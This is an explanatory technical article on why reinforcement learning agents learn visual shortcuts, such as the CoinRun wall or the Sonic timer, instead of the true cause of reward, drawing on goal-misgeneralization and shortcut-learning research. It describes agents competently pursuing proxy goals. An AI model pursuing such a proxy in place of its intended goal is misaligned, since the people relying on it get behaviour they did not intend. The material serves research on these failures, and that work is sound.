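# Why reinforcement learning agents learn easy visual cues instead of the true cause of reward

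## How an agent learns from pixels and reward, and why reward may not single out the true cause

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agents discussed here receive only an image of their surroundings and, after each action, a number that serves as the reward. Agents of this kind play video games, steer simulated robots and, more recently, operate software tools. A typical failure is that an agent scores almost perfectly in training but has learned to act on something that only accompanies the reward, such as a wall, a colour or a timer on the screen. When this cue no longer accompanies the real source of reward, the agent still follows the cue competently but earns little reward.

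At each step the agent receives an observation (here a small colour image) and takes one action from a fixed list. The environment then changes in response, gives a reward (often zero) and produces the next observation. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end, such as success, death or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Most algorithms discount it, so that a reward counts for slightly less the later it comes. Many environments generate each layout, called a level, from a random seed.

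The policy is the function that maps the agent's observations to a probability for each action. A neural network computes these probabilities from pixels, and the program draws the next action from them. Training changes the network's numerical weights, called its parameters.

### The game CoinRun

The running example is CoinRun, a side-scrolling platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left, and the coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles stand between them, and touching one is fatal. An episode ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The agent observes a 64-by-64-pixel image centred on the character. The generator can make a level from any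 seed, so the supply of levels is practically endless.

CoinRun later became part of Procgen, a set of 16 generated games that share the same 15 actions (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*). The best-known experiment on misplaced cues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), uses this version of CoinRun. The agent received a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, and trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In ordinary training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

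### How reward changes the policy

Langosco and colleagues used an actor–critic method, which trains two functions together. The actor is the policy. The critic, or value network, estimates the return that the current policy will collect from the current observation onward. In their agents, both use the same image-processing network. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton and colleagues, 2020) points out that because the coin is the only reward in CoinRun, the critic's estimate is the coin's value times the probability of finishing the level, apart from discounting. With a coin worth 10, an estimate of 6 means roughly a 60% chance.

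The actor improves by following the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the expected return fastest. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give a formula for it that amounts to this:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\right]$$

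Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the policy's probability of taking action $a_t$ when the observation is the image $o_t$. The term with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes this action more probable. The factor in front of it, $A_t$, is the advantage, which is the expected return after taking that action minus the expected return from that situation under the policy's usual behaviour. A positive advantage makes the action more probable next time, and a negative one makes it less probable.

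Suppose the character stands before a gap and the critic estimates a return of 6. The character jumps and later collects the coin for a reward of 10. Ignoring discounting, the estimated advantage of the jump is 10 − 6 = +4, so the update makes jumping more probable on this image and on any image the network processes in a similar way. If the character had walked into the gap, the return would have been 0 and the advantage −6.

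The advantage is a single number for the whole action, so it doesn't indicate which part of the image made the action good. If the agent sees a coin and a wall on its final approach to the coin, and moving right leads to reward, the update strengthens whatever in the network already contributes to moving right on that image. That may be a response to the coin, a response to the wall, a tendency to move right whatever the image shows, or a mixture of these.

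### True cause, correlated cue and shortcut

The true cause is the feature that determines reward, such as the coin in CoinRun. A correlated cue, such as the wall beside the coin, accompanies reward in training but does not determine it. A shortcut is a policy that relies on a correlated cue, so it earns high reward in training but fails when the cue and the true cause no longer appear together. The term comes from work on image classifiers, where *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) used it for decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions.

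An experimenter can test whether an agent has learned a shortcut by pairing tasks with different visual cues than in training. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes this test for robot policies that follow language instructions. In training, task A appears with visual cue A, and task B with visual cue B. In the test, the robot is instructed to do task A but sees cue B, and a policy that has learned the shortcut attempts task B.

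*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the same test outside games, to agents that answer questions using tools. During training, the factual questions carried a particular pair of text tags and usually called for a web search, while mathematics questions called for a Python interpreter. When the experimenters attached the tags to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web.

### Why equal return leaves the choice open

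Suppose one CoinRun policy heads for the coin and another heads for the wall at the end, but both give each action the same probability on every image training can produce. If both start in the same level, they see the same first image, so their first actions have the same probabilities. Under the game's rules, the same action then leads to the same next image, and the argument repeats at every later step. Each possible episode therefore has the same probability under both policies, so their expected returns, values and advantages are identical.

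More training on such levels does not help. If both policies earn the highest possible return, the expected policy gradient is zero for each, so training has no tendency to move the parameters from one toward the other. The policies differ only on images that never appear in training, such as one showing a coin on a platform halfway through the level with open ground beyond it.

Reward can fail to separate two policies even if they don't match action for action. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give a weaker condition that is enough in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They compare the true goal, such as "go to the cheese", with a proxy goal, such as "go to the corner". A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. Training in such a level never provides a signal against pursuing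 the proxy optimally. In a distinguishing level, following the correlated cue earns less reward than following the true cause.

So something other than reward must determine which policy the agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) names two candidates, the model's inductive biases (its built-in tendency toward some solutions over others) and random effects such as the starting values of the parameters.

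Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated inductive bias by training a three-layer, fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right, so shape and location were equally good guides. The network learned location, and fell to random guessing when the objects appeared elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, would have prevented this shortcut. The architecture would therefore determine whether a network could learn location from the same training pictures.

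Which shortcut a model learns can also depend on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on data like the training data. They found that training runs that differed only in their random seed could produce predictors with different shortcuts.

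Chance alone would make the CoinRun result vary from run to run, but Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour across several seeds. A later experiment also suggests that agents behave predictably outside their training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach a particular object in a maze, then gave them mazes with two objects, where the training objective did not determine which one to choose. They fitted one score per object for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

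### Three ways a cue can accompany reward

**The cue is a perfect substitute in training.** In CoinRun, for example, the cue is the end of the level, where the coin always lies in ordinary training. Every training level is then non-distinguishing, and the argument about equal return applies in full. The picture follows the character, so the coin is out of view for much of a level. During that time, even an agent that seeks only coins should run right, because that is where coins have always been. An agent that has learned to run right instead of to seek coins therefore makes a visible mistake only when a coin is in view somewhere else.

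**The cue is an imperfect substitute.** Some training levels separate the cue from the cause, and a policy that follows the cause earns more reward. In principle this favours the right policy, but the difference may be too small for training to act on. Langosco and colleagues tested this in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. They first put the cheese exactly in the upper right corner, then anywhere within a region around that corner, which they enlarged in stages. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

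Their game of keys and chests is similar. The agent earns reward for opening a chest, which uses up a key, but picking up a key earns nothing by itself. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so more keys nearly always meant more reward. At test the ratio was reversed, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

Sometimes the image shows the true cause only imperfectly. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect knowledge that is missing from the photograph, so the most accurate predictor on that data would have to use them, and better optimization would make the classifier rely on them more. In CoinRun, by contrast, a policy that goes for the coin whenever it is visible loses no training reward.

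**The cue exists only in particular levels.** Hilton and colleagues trained one CoinRun agent on a fixed set of 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly over an episode, which suggests that the network had memorized how many steps were left. The features it used for this were irrelevant background objects. In one run the agent completed 99.96% of its training levels and 61.8% of new ones. An agent trained on 100,000 levels completed 99.6% of its training levels and 99.3% of new ones. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, by Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), gives another example, in which an agent for *Sonic the Hedgehog* came to rely on the scoreboard.

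Training on more levels keeps an agent from relying on cues specific to one level, such as its clouds, because those cues don't help it in the next. More levels don't keep an agent from relying on the wall in CoinRun, which is beside the coin in every level the generator makes. For the same reason, the usual test on new levels from the same generator reveals when an agent has memorized backgrounds, but not when it has learned to run for the wall.

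### The standard explanation as an argument

Equal return shows that a shortcut is possible. To explain why agents so often end up with one, researchers usually appeal to some combination of four claims:

1. In training, the cue predicts reward about as well as the true cause does.
2. The network extracts the cue sooner than it extracts the cause.
3. Once the cue earns reward, the signal for learning the cause shrinks.
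4. Too few training episodes penalize the cue.

If all four hold, training should end in a policy that relies on the cue.

The first and last premises concern the levels, and together they show only that a shortcut can survive training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that their theorem on rare distinguishing levels likewise characterizes the possibility of failure and does not model inductive bias. When the cue is a perfect substitute for the true cause, no episode penalizes relying on it, so the fourth premise holds automatically.

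The middle two concern the learner, and they make a possible shortcut likely. Langosco and colleagues expect the proxies that agents learn to be easier than the intended objective, because they use simpler features or give more frequent feedback. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how predictive a feature is from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it, and finds that networks can favor a more available feature over a more predictive one.

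The policy gradient suggests how the learning signal could shrink. When the agent can finish nearly every level using a shortcut, the return and the critic's estimate of it are both close to 10. The advantage of the agent's actions is then close to zero, which leaves little signal to change the policy further. Psychologists call a similar pattern in animals blocking. An animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn about a second cue that predicts it equally well.

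Each premise can fail. If a designer scatters the coins, the wall predicts very little. The cue may be slower to learn than the cause. In a set of bird photographs, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the network learned one shortcut label faster than the true label and another more slowly. The signal for the cause may weaken but still be enough for the agent to learn it. Training may also contain many levels in which the agent loses the reward by following the cue.

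## Observational overfitting: cues that track progress within a level

A cue can predict reward without appearing near it. If a level unfolds in much the same way every time, anything on the screen that changes steadily as the agent advances indicates where the agent is, and therefore which action it should take next. The scoreboard in *Sonic the Hedgehog* is the best-known example.

### The Sonic experiment

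*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) presents a benchmark of 58 Sonic levels, with 11 held back for testing. Most objects and textures in the test levels also occur in training, but the layouts are new. The agent earns reward for moving right, scaled so that reaching the end of any level is worth 9,000, plus a bonus of up to 1,000 for speed.

Song and colleagues trained agents on the other 47 levels until the reward reached 5,000. They then made saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer in the top left corner, along with clouds and background textures. The scenery slides backward as the character runs forward, so the scenery's position tracks progress, as the timer does.

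Suppose the character reaches a pit 12 seconds into a level. A policy that jumps when the timer shows 12 clears the pit about as well as one that responds to the pit. In a new level the pit is somewhere else, so the character jumps at the wrong moment. Even in training the timer is slightly unreliable, because each action has a 25% chance of being delayed by one frame in the benchmark.

Song and colleagues also trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it too reached 5,000. An agent may be able to earn some of that reward without seeing any image, though. Nichol and colleagues tested an algorithm that ignores the screen and replays the action sequences that have earned the most reward so far. It averaged 1,904 on the test levels, while a standard policy-gradient agent that practised on the same levels and saw every frame averaged 1,489.

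Hiding the scoreboard is a better test of whether it does harm. When Song and colleagues covered it with a black rectangle during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one convolutional network (NatureCNN) and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another (IMPALA). The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains are about two and three standard deviations.

However, the scoreboard explains only a small part of the failure. With it hidden, test rewards were still far below the 5,000 in training, though the two aren't strictly comparable because test episodes began at various points within a level. The agents could still use the clouds, and the new layouts were also hard. Cobbe and colleagues note that agents in general struggled to generalize from so few Sonic levels.

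### What a saliency map can show about the cause of an action

The Sonic maps use a method from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. It blurs a small patch of the image, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. For the policy, the saliency of the patch around pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I) - u(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2$$

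where $I$ is the original image, $I'_{ij}$ is the image with that patch blurred, and $u$ gives the network's raw scores for the actions, before it converts them to probabilities. The same procedure works for the critic, with the estimated return in place of the action scores.

A saliency map can describe either the policy or the critic, and the difference matters. A critic can use the timer to estimate how much reward is still to come, even if the policy ignores the timer when it chooses actions. Greydanus and colleagues generally show the critic's saliency in red and the policy's in blue. The Sonic maps are red, but Song and colleagues don't specify which network the maps describe.

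Saliency maps can reveal a shortcut that doesn't show in an agent's ordinary play. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert player of Atari games and added a row of "hint pixels" that encoded the expert's most probable action. Control agents received random pixels. Both groups scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers could not tell them apart by their behaviour. Their saliency maps differed clearly, and showed that the agents with useful hints were responding to the hint pixels.

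In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) showed the limits of saliency maps with another cue that tracks progress, the displayed score in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The score was often as salient as the player's own figure. They altered it in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. Each alteration changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because the character died early, so the agent did depend on the score. But the score's saliency hardly changed, and its changes correlated only weakly with the changes in reward (coefficients of 0.04 to 0.27). The map correctly identified a cue the agent used but gave little indication of how that cue affected its behaviour.

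Few researchers had run such checks. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and only three of the claims had further experimental support. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the maps as mainly an exploratory tool in this field and proposes tracking them systematically over training.

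Blurring one patch at a time can also miss redundant cues. If the timer and the clouds both indicate the character's position, blurring only one of them may leave the output unchanged, even though the agent would fail if both were blurred. To show that the timer causes a jump, an experimenter has to change the timer while keeping the rest of the game the same.

### A definition that separates appearance from layout

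Sonic's levels differ in layout as well as appearance, so a poor test score could come from either. Song and colleagues isolate appearance in a simplified model. All levels share the same underlying states, rewards and rules of movement, and only the picture of the state varies. In the level with seed $\theta$, the agent observes the state $s$ as

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

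Here $f(s)$ is the part of the observation that looks the same in every level, such as the character and the monsters. The function $g_\theta(s)$ gives the part that changes between levels, such as the background, and $h$ combines the two into one observation. Because $g_\theta$ also depends on $s$, the background within a single level can reveal the state as fully as the character does. Observational overfitting means overfitting to $g_\theta$, which varies between levels and is irrelevant to the underlying dynamics.

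The generalization gap measures the damage. It is the average return on the $n$ training levels minus the expected return over all levels the generator can make:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\theta_i}(\pi) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[R_\theta(\pi)\big]$$

where $R_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. A policy that ignores $g_\theta$ earns the same in every level, so its gap is zero. Any gap in this model therefore comes from reliance on $g_\theta$.

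The timer fits the model less neatly than the clouds do, since it looks the same in every level. But if $s$ is the character's position, the timer's reading at $s$ depends on the level, so the timer belongs in $g_\theta$.

The wall beside the coin in CoinRun belongs in $f$, so relying on it is not observational overfitting and leaves no gap.

Observational overfitting also differs from memorizing a sequence of actions, which is what the replay algorithm for Sonic does. Such a sequence uses no observations, so one delayed action mistimes every action after it. But the clouds still indicate the character's true position after a delay. Relying on the timer is closer to memorizing a sequence. A network without memory can't count its own steps, but it can use a clock in the image to reproduce a fixed sequence.

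### Why training leaves weight on the irrelevant part

Song and colleagues analyse the problem in the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the state changes linearly and the cost is quadratic. In its smallest version, the state is a single number $s$ whose square averages 1. The agent chooses an action $a$, the next state is $s + a$, and the cost is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s+a)^2$. The best action is $a = -s$, which makes the cost zero.

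Let the agent observe two numbers, $f = s$ and $g_\theta = \theta s$, where $\theta$ is $+1$ in some levels and $-1$ in others. The policy is linear, $a = k_1 f + k_2 g_\theta$. In a level with $\theta = +1$, both observations equal $s$, so the expected cost is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + k_1 + k_2)^2$$

Every pair of weights that adds up to $-1$ is optimal. The pair $(-1, 0)$ uses only the relevant observation, $(0, -1)$ uses only the irrelevant one, and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ uses both equally. A level with $\theta = -1$ requires $k_1 - k_2 = -1$, so only $(-1, 0)$ is optimal in both levels.

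Gradient descent on the first level alone generally doesn't reach $(-1, 0)$. The derivative of the cost with respect to each weight is $1 + k_1 + k_2$, so every step changes both weights by the same amount and their difference stays constant. From $(0, 0)$, training ends at $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. In a level with $\theta = -1$, the contributions of these two weights cancel, so the agent does nothing and the average cost is $\tfrac12$ instead of zero. From $(0, -0.6)$, training ends at $(-0.2, -0.8)$, with most of the weight on the irrelevant observation.

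In the general version, the state has $n$ numbers and the irrelevant part has $p$. Gradient descent again changes the weights only in directions in which the training observations vary. Song and colleagues solve the case of $m$ training levels whose irrelevant parts do not overlap. Starting from zero, training puts $m/(m+1)$ of the required weight on $f$ and $1/(m+1)$ on each level's own $g_\theta$. The relevant part therefore gets half the weight with one training level and $10/11$ with ten. With $n = 10$ and $p = 1{,}000$, their formula gives an expected cost over all levels of about 1.26 after training on one level and about 0.05 after ten, compared with 5 for doing nothing.

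Random starting weights add a second error. Training never changes the component of these weights that lies in directions no training observation reaches, but that component still affects the agent's actions in new levels. In the same example with ten levels, starting weights with a variance of 1 add about 50 to the expected cost, while weights a tenth as large would add 0.5. This error is noise left over from the starting weights, unlike the share $1/(m+1)$, which reflects a cue that the agent has learned.

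When the control problem continues indefinitely instead of ending after one step, the loss is no longer convex and the gap has no such formula. In experiments on this version, Song and colleagues found that the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions, whereas it does not grow this way in the one-step formula. They suggest that gradient descent finds worse solutions because the loss is non-convex. Deeper and wider policies had smaller gaps.

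The underlying task also matters. When standard simulated control tasks used the same kind of observation, with 10 training levels each, training clearly improved performance on new levels in some tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but not in others.

### Whether the features or the decisions are at fault

An agent can fail in a new level because its network doesn't extract the true cause, or because the network extracts it but lets other features determine the action. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate these by dividing the network in two. An encoder turns the image into features, and a decision network turns the features into an action. They then compare three returns in the test environment:

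- $A$, after training both parts there;
- $B$, after keeping the original encoder and retraining only the decision network there;
- $C$, with both parts as they were.

The recognition regret is $A - B$, the return lost because of the old encoder. The decision regret is $B - C$, the return that could be recovered by using the same features better. If $A = 1$, $B = 0.9$ and $C = 0.3$, the recognition regret is 0.1 and the decision regret is 0.6, so the encoder still supplies most of what the task requires. Hüyük and colleagues call such features over-specific because they include irrelevant detail along with the necessary information. Features are under-specific when most of the regret is recognition regret, because the encoder leaves out something necessary.

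They illustrate both recognition regret and decision regret in Minigrid, a set of small mazes. The agent has to fetch a key and open a door at the north end, centre or south end of a wall. In training, each location always had its own door colour (red, green or blue), and in the test every door was grey. An agent that saw the whole image lost 0.91 of the return in the test, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and 0.65 of this was decision regret. When false doors of the same colour hid the true location, so that only colour was informative, the loss was 0.84, including 0.61 of recognition regret. An agent that saw every door as grey lost nothing. The split between the two kinds of regret is uncertain for the first agent because both varied widely over five runs.

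The Pong experiment is a controlled counterpart to Sonic. Hüyük and colleagues made the game fully deterministic, ended each episode at the first point, and added a progress bar that counted frames. They also placed a synthetic picture beside the game and used a random function to compute it from the positions of the ball and paddles. One test changed the starting state by letting the game run for up to 21 frames before the counter began, and the other changed the functions that generated the synthetic pictures. All agents played almost perfectly in training.

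| What the agent saw | Return lost with new starting states | Return lost with new synthetic pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Game, counter and synthetic picture | 0.655 | 0.699 |
| Game and synthetic picture | 0.001 | 0.642 |
| Counter only | 0.954 | 0.023 |
| Game only | 0.001 | 0.006 |

The first column shows that an agent that could see the ball, the paddles and the counter lost about two thirds of the return when the counter and the game fell out of step. Hiding the counter in training removed almost all of this loss. This is much stronger evidence than the 10% gain in Sonic, because the test changed only the relation between the counter and the game. Nearly all of the first agent's loss was decision regret (0.652), so its encoder still extracted enough about the game to play well.

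For the agent that saw only the counter, most of the loss was recognition regret, which makes its features under-specific. But in a small worked example, Hüyük and colleagues classify a policy that reads a timestamp as over-specific. The classifications differ because the worked example always uses the same new starting state, so a retrained decision network can attach a new sequence of actions to the same clock. In Pong, the starting state varies between episodes, so no single sequence works. The same cue can therefore produce either kind of regret, depending on the test, and the kind of regret indicates which part of the network needs retraining for that test.

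Hüyük and colleagues tried to reduce over-specific features in the mazes by narrowing the encoder's output from 64 channels, leaving less room for irrelevant detail. Decision regret fell, but recognition regret rose and total regret did not improve. The narrower encoder had come to rely on the colour of the door, the part they wanted it to discard.

### Backgrounds that move with the body

The same problem arises in simulated robots, where the scenery can move in step with the agent's body. Song, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Framework for Generalization in Visual RL under Dynamic Scene Perturbations*, examined a task in which a two-legged "cheetah" has to run. They mapped which pixels most affected the critic and found that the ground affected it more than the cheetah did. The agent had trained with an existing method, SVEA, which blends random photographs into the training images.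 Each photograph stayed still across the three consecutive frames the agent saw at once, so the ground remained the only scenery whose movement matched the cheetah's.

Their own method shifts the photograph in a random direction from frame to frame, so that some of the background movement is unrelated to the task. It also changes the encoder to process each frame separately at first. In a test that kept the ground but changed other scenery, SVEA scored 251 and the new method 317. When videos replaced the whole background, SVEA fell to 112 and the new method only to 301. Reliance on the ground would produce this pattern, but the second test also had more distracting scenery, and the encoder change may account for part of the gain.

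Irrelevant detail is still a problem in more recent work. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) tries to separate relevant from irrelevant image features and trains the policy only on the relevant ones. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a visual generalization gap much like the one above, with the dynamics and rewards fixed. Its tests hold the task state constant and vary the background, the distracting objects or the agent's appearance. A drop in return under these changes shows that the policy is sensitive to appearance, but not that the agent was using the background to track its progress, since unfamiliar pixels can disrupt an encoder in other ways. The Pong test distinguishes these explanations because it changes only the counter's timing and keeps its familiar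 appearance.

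## Simplicity bias and availability: what makes a cue easy to learn

A network can rely on a timer or a wall only if it can extract that feature from the image, and some features are much easier to extract than others. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to fit data with simpler functions or features when several would work. It is probably the most common explanation of shortcuts, but researchers don't agree on what "simple" means. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, wrote that the notion "remains vague", and Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, still found no consensus.

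### Competing meanings of "simple"

A feature can be simple in the sense of being linear in the input, which means that comparing a weighted sum of the pixel values with a threshold can detect it. Shah and colleagues extend this by counting how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. In their synthetic data, one coordinate needed only one piece. Each of the others divided the two classes into five alternating slabs, which takes four pieces. Every coordinate predicted the label perfectly, but the trained networks used only the linear one. Scrambling it across examples reduced performance to chance, while scrambling all the slab coordinates changed almost nothing. The networks still relied on the linear coordinate alone when noise limited it to 95% accuracy and the slab coordinates still predicted the label perfectly.

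"Simple" can also mean low-frequency, which describes a function whose output changes slowly as its input changes. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes research that found that networks learn the low-frequency parts of a function early in training. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a frequency-based measure of simplicity bias, because earlier measures relied on carefully controlled datasets.

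"Simple" can also mean needing few bits to specify. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, instead rank features by the least complex network that can extract them, which amounts to counting processing steps. A feature may also be easy to learn because it covers many pixels.

According to Paren, most of these measures probably agree outside specially constructed functions. But they can rank two cues differently. For example, a 64-by-64 image could indicate "jump" by lighting up a particular pixel. It could instead have a background of stripes one pixel wide, vertical for "jump" and horizontal otherwise, with the light and dark stripes swapping places at random.

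| Meaning of "simple" | One lit pixel | Fine stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in the input | One weight is enough | No weighted sum works |
| Low frequency | The answer changes once as the pixel brightens | The answer can change twice between a pattern and its inverse |
| Short description | 12 bits to name the pixel, then a trivial rule | No position to name, but a longer rule |
| Few processing steps | One | At least two |
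| Large in pixels | 1 pixel | 4,096 pixels |

No weighted sum of the pixel values can tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones. In both directions, a striped pattern and its inverse average to plain grey, so the average score is the same. The lit pixel is simpler on most of these measures, but the stripes are far larger.

A short description doesn't guarantee easy learning either. Paren trained networks on parity features, in which the label depends on whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. About half the bits matter, and the network has to discover which. For a 16-bit feature there are 12,870 choices, so specifying the right one takes fewer than 14 bits. But no single bit correlates with the label, and changing any relevant bit flips the label. With 8,000 training examples, a small fully connected network reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits. Ten times as many examples raised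 the limit to 22 bits, although specifying a 22-bit feature takes only about 6 more bits.

### Setting predictivity and availability separately

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* uses availability, how easily a network can extract a feature, instead of choosing among these meanings. The experimenters generated data in which they could set availability separately from predictivity, how reliably the feature indicates the right answer in the training data.

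Every example has a class $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and two hidden numbers. The number $z_s$ is the potential shortcut, and $z_c$ is the "core" feature, which plays the part of the true cause. They follow a normal distribution whose centre depends on the class:

$$\begin{bmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{bmatrix} \Big|\; y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\left(\begin{bmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \sigma_{sc} \\ \sigma_{sc} & 1 \end{bmatrix}\right)$$

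The best guess from one feature alone is that feature's sign. The feature's predictivity is the probability that this guess is right, which depends only on the mean $\mu$. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a mean of 1.04 gives 85%.

The network never receives $z_s$ and $z_c$ directly. The generator multiplies each by a random direction $w_i$ in a 100-dimensional space and by an amplification $\alpha_i$, then adds the two results:

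$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

Amplifying a feature makes it vary over a wider range, which has much the same effect as copying it into more inputs. Amplification does not change predictivity, because a classifier can undo it by dividing. The generator can also pass a feature through several random nonlinear layers before adding it. The number of these layers is the feature's nesting, and a deeply nested feature takes more steps to recover.

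Some use of the shortcut is justified, because it carries a little information that the core feature lacks. The measure of bias therefore compares the network with a statistically optimal classifier. In the experiments, the shortcut has a predictivity of 85%, the core feature has a predictivity of 90%, and the correlation is 0.6. Under these conditions, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut and is right about 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature alone.

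To see what a network relies on, the experimenters tested it on 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$, spaced evenly on a grid, and calculated

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\, \text{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\, \text{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of combinations, and $\hat{y}_i$ is 1 if the network predicts the positive class and 0 otherwise. A network scores $+1$ if it uses only the shortcut and $-1$ if it uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

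When both features were 90% predictive, networks preferred the more amplified one. In the best-known result, the shortcut was 85% predictive and the core feature 90%, but the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much, and the bias was 0.53. Bias is the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's, so zero means optimal use of the two features, not equal use. The formula gives the optimal classifier a reliance of about $-0.67$ here, where a negative value means a preference for the core feature, so the network's reliance was about $-0.14$. Amplification removed most of the preference the network should have had for the core feature, and the network used the two almost equally.

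### Pixel footprint, nonlinearity and depth

The same experimenters turned the two hidden numbers into pictures. The colour of a circle encoded $z_s$ and the colour of a square encoded $z_c$, and both shapes appeared at random positions. Only their size differed, so the experiment isolates the effect of how many pixels each cue covers. The circle covered between one and five times a base area of 400 pixels. When the two cues were equally predictive, ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, became more biased toward the circle as the circle grew. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased toward the circle even when the circle was less predictive.

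The area a cue covers also matters in photographs. The Waterbirds dataset contains images of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, and networks often classify the background instead of the bird. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of background, or turning the background grey each made ResNet-18 more accurate on images where the bird and background conflicted.

Linear networks were nearly unbiased in the synthetic experiments, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced a bias, and adding layers increased it. If a feature is amplified 64 times, a linear network can give it a weight 64 times smaller, so its best solution doesn't depend on amplification.

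### Why a network learns some features first

The kernel account explains the order of learning by asking how training on one example changes the network's output on another. For a small step of gradient descent, the effect is proportional to

$$k(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $\theta$ its parameters. This function is called the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same parameter changes would raise the output on both examples, as when two images share a feature to which the network already responds.

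The values of $k$ for every pair of training examples form a matrix $K$. In an extremely wide network, $K$ stays almost constant during training. If the network minimizes squared error, its outputs $f_t$ then move toward the correct labels $Y$ at the rate $\eta K(Y - f_t)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

Some patterns of outputs across the training set keep their shape when multiplied by $K$ and only change in size. These are the eigenvectors $v_i$, and the factor by which each one grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. An eigenfunction is the same idea extended from the training examples to all possible inputs. If the network's outputs start at zero, the error along each pattern shrinks independently:

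$$\langle v_i, Y - f_t \rangle = e^{-\eta \lambda_i t} \langle v_i, Y \rangle$$

Suppose one pattern has an eigenvalue of 10 and another has an eigenvalue of 1. When $\eta t = 0.3$, only 5% of the error remains along the first pattern, but 74% remains along the second. The network fits the leading eigenfunctions first, so it quickly learns a cue that matches them. Little error may then remain to drive learning of a second feature.

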